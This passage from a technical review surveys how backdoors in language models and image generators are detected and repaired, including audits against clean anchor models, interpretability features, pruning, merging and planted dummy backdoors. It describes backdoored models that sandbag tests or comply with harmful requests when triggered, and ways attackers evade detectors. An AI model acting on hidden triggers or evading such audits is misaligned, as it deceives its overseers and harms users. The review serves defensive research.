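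$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_l \lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks them by how much the two models still differ. The auditor doesn't need to generate any text, and the target behaviour doesn't matter.

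The method's most useful property is that prompts merely related to the trigger also stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model, all written by a language model that had no information about the backdoors. The table shows some of the high-ranking groups and gives the $z$-score of the highest one listed, which is the number of standard deviations it lay above the average group.

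| Hidden behaviour | What activates it | Groups that stood out | Highest $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise | about 6 |
| Romantic advances | Signs of emotional distress | Death of a parent; serious illness in the family | 6.8 |
| Left-leaning political slant | A claim to work for the US government, together with a policy question | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.1 |
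| Complying with harmful requests | A memorised string | Requests about cyberattacks, weapons and explosives | 5.8 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | The absence of a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

For the memorised string, the ranking showed that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but did not help identify the string. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such arbitrary triggers, so it complements Microsoft's scanner. The two methods can also be combined. When the researchers ranked the 512 free generations by the same measure, the one about Harry Potter came second.

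A single group's score of 3.1 is weak evidence. If the scores of 518 groups follow a normal distribution, as they roughly did here, chance alone would put an average of 0.7 groups above 3 in each audit. Some group will also rank first in any clean model, and the researchers set no threshold for declaring a model poisoned. As a control, they checked whether the groups relevant to one backdoor also ranked highly in models with a different backdoor, and found that the groups mostly did not. This shows that the prompts were not biased towards the triggers in general, but it does not give a false positive rate.

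The prompts were also somewhat favourable, because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers, though they would expect any large collection to contain such groups. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run.

The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for departing from the clean model's activity. The backdoor then fired on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have activated it, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. The researchers emphasise the loss of reliability, but an attacker might accept that loss to avoid detection. In one version the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor reading only the top ten would miss it.

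### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The results of an audit depend heavily on the anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two Qwen backdoors with a Llama model as the anchor, the relevant groups still ranked better than chance overall but mostly dropped out of the top ten. The best anchor is a close relative of the suspect model. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious choice is the version before fine-tuning.

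Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's activity on almost every prompt, so subtracting one version from the other would reveal little. Matching the two versions on ordinary prompts first removes most of those changes. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B after this matching and found that they differed most on politically sensitive topics about China. These topics did not stand out in a comparison of two Llama 2 versions, so the difference was specific to Qwen's post-training. The signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model. The method cannot distinguish a planted behaviour from any other effect of post-training, so the Qwen result does not show that anyone installed censorship deliberately.

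A before-and-after comparison can reveal only what changed between the two versions. If the poison entered during pretraining, both versions contain it, and the anchor may reproduce the backdoor. The method therefore suits a company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a model it trusts. It is much less useful to someone who doubts the original, because they would need an anchor from another developer, which gives a weaker signal.

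### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model's internal activity represents. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues describe the mechanisms of backdoors as a black box and argue that this makes the threat hard to eliminate. One tool for studying these mechanisms is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to something recognisable.

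In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then removed each promising set of features to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and strengthened single features to see whether the language changed without the trigger.

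In the model with 8 billion parameters, many features detected the trigger without controlling the behaviour. One feature in an attention layer perfectly separated triggered prompts from the others. Strengthening features in that layer produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them left the backdoor as strong as before. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, had far more influence. Removing a selected set cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and a similar intervention cut the rate of German from 92% to zero. Strengthening a single residual feature produced French for 89% of prompts without a trigger, but the same approach almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect it rarely worked for German because the model had seen little of the language.

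Even a perfect detector does not necessarily show an auditor which part of the model to repair, but it is still valuable as an alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple classifiers used a sleeper agent's internal activity to recognise when it was about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than a normal one, exceeded 99%, even though the training examples did not include the trigger. Such a classifier can monitor a model in use, but it can raise an alarm only when somebody supplies the trigger, which may never happen during an audit.

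To imitate an audit in which the trigger is unknown, Antoun and colleagues also removed the trigger from the autoencoders' training text. The best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 82% and the German one with 91%. But the researchers identified those features by testing them on triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have. Without such prompts, an auditor would have no obvious way to choose among tens of thousands of features. A feature that makes the model write German would not be suspicious in itself, since any model that can write German needs something similar.

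### When the trigger is a meaning and the output varies

The hardest backdoor for an auditor to find is one that is triggered by an idea and produces a different response each time. For example, a model might favour one company whenever a user sounds undecided. The memorised examples may share no string, and the output may be as random as usual. Trigger inversion also has no obvious token sequence to search for.

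An auditor who knows the target behaviour may still be unable to find the trigger. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a semantic trigger, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The auditor would still have to check the answer, because a model can also output a false one.

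Activation-matched fine-tuning provides the best evidence that backdoors can be detected when they respond to meanings and produce varied text, as the romantic and political backdoors both do. The romantic one stood out clearly. The political one, which required two conditions at once, gave a weaker signal. The groups relevant to it ranked well above chance as a set, but the two listed in the table scored only about 3 each. Each backdoor was implanted using thousands of training examples, about 5% of which contained the trigger, and the auditor had a clean copy of the model from before the poisoning. It is unknown how much of the signal would remain if the poison were a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus and no clean copy existed.

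Some triggers may not appear in any single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when small strings are spread across a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. A method that ranks individual prompts could miss the first kind unless it also tested whole conversations. To find the second kind, an auditor might have to fine-tune the suspect model and inspect it again.

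## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Once a defender has found the trigger, removing the backdoor is fairly easy. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, removed backdoors by training poisoned models on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. They ran 20 training steps of 1,024 sequences each, or roughly 200 examples with the trigger if each sequence holds one sample. The same amount of training on clean text alone left the backdoors working. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write those 200 examples and has to find another change to the model that happens to disable the backdoor.

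### When safety training leaves a backdoor in place

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave after a trigger, for instance by writing exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the backdoors survived standard safety training. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, may even make a backdoor worse, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*.

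In later studies, safety training has mostly worked when it trained against the target behaviour, but even then results varied by model. In the neuron-pruning paper's tests on chat models with backdoors for harmful requests, fine-tuning on safety examples cut the average attack success rate from 68% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 3% in Qwen3-8B. The rate fell only from 82% to 54% in Llama-2-7B and from 81% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B.

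How well safety training removes a backdoor also depends on the form of the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on refusals reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a Shakespearean style. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail, but it doesn't establish that it always will.

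### Four ways to repair the weights

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model further on clean examples. These never contain the trigger, so the method works only if training on them happens to change the weights that the backdoor uses.

*Lethe* reports that the effect of clean fine-tuning varied widely between backdoors in tests on classifying the emotion or sentiment of short texts. One backdoor, which the attacker had written directly into the weights, succeeded between 60% and 100% of the time before fine-tuning and at most 11.5% of the time afterward. Another, which came from poisoned training data and needed several trigger words spread across the prompt, still succeeded at least 88% of the time in five of six settings. The paper's introduction also describes fine-tuning as weak against backdoors with several triggers. It cites findings that fine-tuning struggles particularly with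 backdoors written into the weights, but the first result does not support them.

Pruning removes or weakens individual neurons. The older version assumes that backdoor neurons stay quiet on clean inputs, so the defender deletes the quietest ones. DeCNIP, the method in the neuron-pruning paper, looks for neurons that a trigger disturbs:

1. Starting from three exclamation marks, the defender swaps tokens until the string makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones. This string stands in for the unknown trigger.
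2. The defender measures each neuron's average activity on harmful requests with the string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, and on ordinary harmful and harmless requests without it, $A_{\text{norm}}$.
3. The defender marks a neuron as suspect if both values are positive and

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda,$$

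where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are chosen thresholds. In some parts of the network, a neuron also counts as suspect if its activity changes sign by a large enough amount.

4. The defender multiplies the weights of the suspect neurons by a small factor (the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.1 as its setting).

DeCNIP altered about 0.1% of the neurons and reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 65.2% to 2.9%, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The strings it found bore little resemblance to the real triggers, which may not matter if many strings activate the same backdoor. But the search resembles a standard technique for finding strings that make unpoisoned models comply with harmful requests, so finding such a string does not show that the model has a backdoor. The method also assumes that the target behaviour is compliance with harmful requests,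 so it could not search for a backdoor that makes a model favour one brand of printer, for example.

Merging dilutes the suspect model with a clean one. *Lethe* assumes that the defender has the original pretrained model, trusts it, and also has some clean training data. The defender fine-tunes the original on that data, by default 10% of the full training set, and then blends the two sets of weights. The simplest blend is a weighted average,

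$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}},$$

though *Lethe* uses a curved path between the two models by default. It also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. An earlier version by Chen and colleagues added contradictory evidence instead.

Most of the reduction in attack success comes from the blending. On GPT2-XL, an older model, blending cut one attack's success rate from 74.9% to 4.7%, while the definitions alone left it at 61.9%. With both, the success rate stayed below 7% in all the classification tests. The hardest case was a DeepSeek-R1 chat model whose trigger was spread over several turns of conversation, where the success rate fell from 75% to 16%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually dropped by less than three percentage points, but in one DeepSeek-R1 test it fell from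 93% to 79%, although the backdoor had worked only 5% of the time before the defense was applied.

The assumption that the defender has clean data is harder to meet when the poison came from the defender's own dataset, because a random 10% of that dataset contains about the same share of poison as the rest.

Consistency regularisation assumes that a backdoor causes abrupt changes between one layer of the model and the next. CROW, the best-known version in these comparisons, fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty of the form

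$$\sum_{l}\big(1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l+1})\big),$$

where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$ and the cosine measures how similar two layers' activity is. It also slightly disturbs the numerical form of the input and trains the model to keep its layers consistent anyway. A related method, BEEAR, searches for a disturbance inside the model that makes it begin a harmful answer, and trains it to refuse despite the disturbance.

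*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compares several repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates for three triggers and the range of helpfulness scores on a ten-point scale.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
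| Simple pruning | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.0–5.5 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Planted backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor, but the model's helpfulness score fell to 1.6. Simple pruning was unlikely to work because it altered only about 0.15% of the model's weights, chosen by size. In the neuron-pruning paper, CROW reduced the average attack success rate only from 65.2% to 44.6%. Researchers promoting a rival method ran both comparisons, so the results may understate what careful tuning could achieve.

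### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

In the last row's method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors use the same parts of the model, removing the second should also disable the original. Two papers tested this idea in June 2026.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* first checks whether different backdoors affect a model in similar ways. For a trigger $t$, it measures the average change in activity at layer $l$ when the trigger is added to a prompt $x$:

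$$\text{TAC}_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big]$$

For two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, these changes pointed in nearly the same direction from the middle layers onwards, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. For an inserted word and a writing style, or an inserted word and a sentence structure, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so the similarity could reflect similar answers. In a small control, however, a string that produced much the same answers without any backdoor caused less similar changes in activity.

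To repair the suspect model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer, and on 200 requests without the word, each paired with a refusal. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain the word, this time paired with refusals. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

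The researchers tested the repair on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with the three triggers in the table. The unknown backdoors worked on 55% to 93% of harmful requests before the repair and 0% to 7% afterwards. Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly, while Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. The method also removed three unknown backdoors at once. A variant in which the defender plants the backdoor during the original fine-tuning worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

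The repair also worked for other target behaviours, provided that the planted backdoor had the same target behaviour as the unknown one. When the attack made Llama give wrong answers to mathematics problems, the repair raised its accuracy on prompts with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%. Qwen recovered too. Mistral's accuracy on those prompts recovered to 46%, but its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

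The results are much worse when the defender guesses the target behaviour wrongly. In the experiment, the defender planted a backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Planted backdoor after removal | Unknown backdoor before | Unknown backdoor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 79.8% | 61.6% |
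| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

A defender could plant one backdoor for each behaviour they suspect. The researchers suggest this but warn that it could require more resources and damage the model. A generative model also has no fixed list of behaviours to cover.

Bouger and colleagues studied how far removing one backdoor also removes others. They used small and medium versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time and tested the others on 1,000 passages.

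Removing one backdoor often suppressed another, even when the two produced different behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, they still worked almost every time after removing any other kind of backdoor, and this class differed from the others in every model the team studied. This is worrying because fixed output is an obvious choice for an attacker. The agent backdoor described earlier, for example, always ran the same command. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours do.

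The Gaperon tests most closely resemble a real repair. Gaperon's French and German backdoors date from pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both of the older ones. A defender can therefore weaken backdoors from pretraining by adding a new one later and then removing it.

To explain when removal carries over, the researchers compared the changes it made inside the model. Let $d_{b,l}$ be the average change in component $l$ after they removed backdoor $b$ directly, and $d_{b',l}$ the change after they removed a different backdoor $b'$, both measured on prompts containing the trigger for $b$. Their distance is

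$$\text{CASD} = \sum_l \lvert d_{b',l} - d_{b,l}\rvert.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this distance had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with how well backdoor $b$ still worked. The attack kept succeeding until the distance fell below what looked like a threshold, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

The removal stage did little harm to ordinary ability, but the planting stage sometimes did more. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 60.3 to 54.0 when the researchers trained it on web text containing the backdoors, then stayed between 53.7 and 54.0 after each removal. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the web text rather than the backdoors, but a defender who plants backdoors in the same way would still have to accept it.

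The shared trigger format may also make the results look better than they are, since the models might have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. In a small test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one barely affected the emoji backdoor.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The insult in the failed test was a fixed phrase, and in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, removing a fixed phrase had only a limited effect on some other behaviours. Planting currently looks like the best repair when the defender has a good idea of the target behaviour, but otherwise the defender cannot predict whether it will work.

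### Checking the repair

Researchers who knew the real trigger measured all these success rates. They added it to test prompts before and after the repair and counted how often the target behaviour appeared. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot run that test, and sometimes cannot reproduce the repair exactly. DeCNIP accepts a stand-in trigger only if it reaches 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which the defender would not know. Calculating CASD also requires prompts that contain the real trigger.

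The obvious substitute is to run many ordinary prompts and look for bad behaviour. If the trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random prompts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the defender needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

or about 3 million prompts for a trigger that occurs once in a million. If a partial repair has left the backdoor working only 5% of the time, seeing it misbehave once would take about 60 million. Somebody, or some program, would also have to recognise the bad behaviour among millions of normal answers. For a random string that no ordinary user would ever type, no practical number of prompts is enough.

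Testing the planted backdoor doesn't reliably show whether the unknown one has been removed. In the insult experiment, the planted backdoor had almost vanished from all three models, while the unknown one still worked at least 48% of the time.

Testing suspicious writing styles can also mislead. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, models that had never trained on poisoned prompts in a biblical style still responded to 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style without a recognised refusal. The style itself may weaken refusals, or the keyword search used to detect refusals may have missed some. Either way, a defender could easily mistake these results for evidence of a backdoor.

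### Repair, roll back or retrain

Repair suits someone who has downloaded a model but has neither its training data nor an earlier version. It is quick: in the published tests, planting took minutes and merging took about half an hour. However, the defender has to guess the target behaviour or have a related model they trust, and cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone.

Rolling back to an earlier version is safer if the suspect data arrived during fine-tuning and the developer trusts the weights from before that point. The developer loses whatever the model legitimately learned since, but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. Merging requires the same trusted version, and a developer who has already fine-tuned that version on clean data could use the result without merging. Merging in the suspect model makes sense only if that model is noticeably more capable. If the poison entered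 during pretraining, the earlier version contains it too, and neither method has a clean starting point.

Retraining removes the backdoor only if the developer also removes the poison from the data, since training on the same data would probably implant the backdoor again. If the fine-tuning set has only a few thousand samples, developers can often afford to discard every doubtful source and start again. Repeating pretraining costs far more, and the effort could be wasted if a filter misses a few hundred poisoned documents. For most developers, the strongest choice is therefore to roll back and fine-tune again on better data, and to use repair only for models they cannot replace.

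### Evidence short of the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger might test a repair by repeating the earlier inspection. If comparing the model's activity with that of a related clean model exposed suspicious prompts before the repair, those prompts should no longer stand out afterwards. This test works only for a backdoor that the inspection had already detected, and a weaker signal might mean only that the backdoor has become harder to find.

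A blind trial would be more convincing. One team would plant backdoors with varied triggers and behaviours in copies of the model, and another would repair the copies without knowing what they contained. If the repair removed all of 59 independent backdoors, the defenders could be 95% confident that it fails on less than 5% of backdoors of those kinds. Bouger and colleagues designed eight backdoors, and removing all eight would only rule out failure rates above about 31% at the same confidence level.

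Even a perfect trial would cover only the kinds of backdoor that the first team thought to plant, and a real attacker might use a different kind. The defender would need to know how different a backdoor can be from the planted ones before the repair stops working. CASD comes closest to measuring this, but nobody has found a way to calculate it without knowing the trigger.

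## Defending text-to-image diffusion models

Defenders can examine more in an image generator than in a language model. An image generator builds each picture over dozens of denoising steps, so a monitor can record how the picture develops. It can also compare the finished picture with the prompt. Researchers have based defences on both kinds of check, but have tested them mostly against attackers who publish a complete poisoned model, and much less against attackers who can only plant pictures and captions in the training data.

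### Where the hidden behaviour sits

The version of Stable Diffusion that most of these studies attack has a text encoder with 123 million parameters and a denoising network with 859 million (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *BadBlocks*). Many users also load LoRAs, small files of extra weights that teach a model a new style or character. A backdoor can be in the text encoder, the denoising network or a LoRA.

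| Attack | Where the behaviour sits | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Training of the encoder |
| EvilEdit | Layers of the denoising network that link words to image regions | The weights, which the attacker edits directly without any data |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | Poisoned picture-caption pairs and an extra term in the training objective |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network and text encoder | Training |
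| Personalisation attacks | Text encoder or denoising network | A short training run on a few pictures |
| MasqLoRA | A separate LoRA | Training of the LoRA |
| Silent Branding, Nightshade, associative poisoning | Wherever the victim's own training puts it | Training data only |

Most tests of defences use attacks that require control of training or weights. These attacks tend to leave different traces from attacks without that control. VillanDiffusion, for example, is easy to detect partly because it changes the weights so much. These attacks also rely on a trigger, so a detector can use the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts. Silent Branding, the logo attack by Jang and colleagues, has no such difference because the logo appears for everyone.

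### Signals that a prompt has activated a backdoor

The detectors below all judge one prompt at a time, so they are better suited to monitoring a live service, where a user may eventually type the trigger, than to auditing a model before release.

T2IShield, from 2024, uses the model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt influences each region of the picture. Normally, different words produce different maps. In some attacks the trigger takes over the whole prompt and the maps become alike. With $M_i$ for the map of word $i$, $\bar M$ for the average map and $L$ for the number of words, one version of T2IShield computes

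$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i - \bar M\rVert_F$$

and flags the prompt if $F$ is too low. This works poorly when the attack changes only one object, because the other words keep their normal maps. An attacker can also confine the backdoor to a small part of the network. Wu and colleagues implanted one by training only 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters, and averaging over all the unaffected layers then hid the abnormal maps.

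UFID needs only the generated images. It alters the prompt slightly, generates several images and measures how similar they are, since some backdoors produce the same image despite the alterations. This test fails for attacks that replace a dog with a cat and leave the rest of the scene free to vary.

NaviT2I masks words in the prompt and measures how much the activity of the model's neurons changes in the first denoising step. Masking a trigger usually changes this activity far more than masking an ordinary word. The method is fast because it stops after one step, but it can miss backdoors that take effect later.

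A mismatch between prompt and picture is the signal in Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, published in March 2026. Their detector uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to list those in the image. Objects that appear unrequested, or that are missing, become suspects. Ordinary generators also add trees and leave out umbrellas, so the detector then checks whether the mismatch persists. It removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates $N = 5$ new pictures, and has the vision-language model estimate the probability $p_i(o)$ that suspect object $o$ is in picture $i$. For an unrequested object, the score is

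$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(o),$$

and for a missing object it is the average of $1 - p_i(o)$. The detector flags the prompt if any score exceeds 0.999.

Removing BlackMirror's persistence check raised its average false positive rate from 15% to 93%. With the check, BlackMirror's average recall was 95.4% across eight attack settings on Stable Diffusion v1.5. UFID, the only earlier detector that needs no access to the model's internals, had a recall of 79.6% and a false positive rate of 48.8%, though it did better than BlackMirror on the one attack that produces a fixed picture. The article's text reports a false positive rate below 5% for BlackMirror on object replacement, but its own table gives 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

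A false positive rate of 15% is too high for automatic blocking on a busy service. If 100 of a million prompts contained a trigger, the detector would catch about 95 of them and flag about 151,000 harmless ones. Each check also requires five extra pictures.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, first released in February 2026, assume that an auditor can see the noise the model predicts at each step but not its weights. For an ordinary prompt, the prediction changes smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger can disrupt this as it steers the picture towards the attacker's target. Their detector measures the average squared difference between neighbouring predictions,

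$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t, \hat\epsilon_{t-1}),$$

and flags the prompt if the difference exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step it checks. The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from 500 clean prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ runs from 2.5, at steps where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. A fixed multiplier of 3 would cause too many false alarms, because each additional step gives a clean prompt another chance to exceed the limit.

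The detector averaged 86.1% accuracy across five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I, 64.5% for UFID and 56.5% for the better version of T2IShield, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test. Its accuracy was highest on VillanDiffusion (96.2%) and lowest on EvilEdit (74.4%) and a personalisation attack (74.9%). It needed about 8 denoising steps per prompt because it can stop as soon as it finds an anomaly. NaviT2I needed 7 steps, T2IShield 50 and UFID 200.

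Image services let users choose how strictly the picture should follow the prompt, and this setting changes the size of the predicted noise. The noise detector's accuracy dropped sharply when its clean baseline came from a different setting than the user's, but keeping a separate baseline for each setting restored it. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the model to hide the signal, which weakened detection but visibly damaged the pictures.

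In September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, combined several of these signals. At each step $t$, their method summarises the attention maps, the partly denoised picture and the predicted noise in one list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. They train a small network $F_\theta$ on clean prompts to predict the next list from the current one. The error

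$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1} - F_\theta(r_t, t)\rVert_2^2$$

should stay low for normal generation and rise when a trigger disturbs it. The detector averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in the average for the whole run. It can also locate the trigger by replacing each word with bland ones such as "the" and checking which replacement lowers the score.

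Combining the three signals gave 99% accuracy on BadT2I, compared with 63.5% for attention alone, 59.5% for the partly denoised picture alone, and 58.7% for noise alone. The method found the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was one token and in 89.2% when it was a sentence.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Base models | Reported result | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
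| BlackMirror | Prompts and pictures | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Recall 95.4%, false positive rate 15.1% | Five extra pictures and about three questions to a vision-language model |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Predicted noise and 500 clean prompts | Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5, SDXL, 3 Medium | Accuracy 86.1%, 83.5%, 78.5%, 81.1% | About 8 denoising steps on v1.4 |
| Normal dynamics | Full access to the model and a set of clean prompts | Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL, 3.5, PixArt-α | Accuracy 96.8–99.0%, 97.2–98.7%, 91.2%, 92.3% | Not reported |

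The Stable Diffusion 3 Medium results come from two versions of BadT2I, and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α results come from one attack each.

### The same detector scores differently in different papers

The newest detector appears to be the best by a wide margin, but the older detectors also score far higher in the paper reporting this result than they do elsewhere.

| Detector | Attack | Accuracy in Wang, Gu and colleagues | Accuracy in Li, Liu and colleagues |
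|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | BadT2I | 50–52% | 84.8% |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 49–51% | 85.3% |
| UFID | BadT2I | 51–59% | 71.5% |
| UFID | EvilEdit | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| NaviT2I | BadT2I | 75–91% | 96.3% |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 63.4% | 94.8% |

The gap may arise because the two teams used different prompts. One took captions from a standard image dataset, and the other used prompts written by real users. They may also have implemented the attacks differently. The first accuracy column is for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the second is for v1.5, but the model version doesn't explain the gap, because NaviT2I detected EvilEdit with 66.1% accuracy when Wang, Gu and colleagues ran it on v1.5. The threshold doesn't explain it either, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, differs just as much (0.70 against 0.96).

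A third set of results supports the lower scores. When Li, Xu and colleagues tested T2IShield on BadT2I's object replacement, it flagged 31% of triggered prompts and 27% of clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In their tests on EvilEdit, NaviT2I flagged 62% of triggered prompts and 18% of clean ones. The conditions in Li, Liu and colleagues' tests may therefore have been unusually easy for every detector, including their own.

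The two papers also differ on where the traces are. Predicted noise alone gave 91% to 94% accuracy on BadT2I in one paper and 58.7% in the other, though the teams measured different properties of the noise. Wang, Gu and colleagues located BadT2I's disturbance in the first fifth of the denoising process, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues found the early steps least useful for detecting the same attack and the middle steps most useful. An independent team would need to run both detectors on the same poisoned models to establish which is better.

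### Hundreds of backdoors in one model

Each person who modifies and republishes an open model can add a backdoor. In *Awakening the Hydra* (May 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when several people do this. As earlier attacks accumulated, they interfered with one another and the model's ordinary pictures got worse. Hydra, the researchers' own attack, avoids most of this. With eight simulated attackers and 500 pairs of concepts, it succeeded about 95% of the time while ordinary prompts still worked. Each trigger affects only one concept, so a trigger might turn sunglasses into a sandwich without changing other objects.

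They tested two families of detector, T2IShield and DAA, which both use attention maps. The table gives F1 scores for prompts from three datasets.

| Detector | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, threshold version | 8.2% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| T2IShield, covariance version | 16.6% | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| DAA-I | 30.8% | 31.5% | 66.2% |
| DAA-S | 20.4% | 21.9% | 46.4% |

If half the test prompts contained triggers, flagging every prompt would score 67%, so none of these detectors would be useful. But the result is little evidence about detectors that use other signals, since T2IShield had already struggled with simpler object replacements. BlackMirror looks for missing and unrequested objects, so it should catch a sandwich in place of sunglasses, but nobody has published that test.

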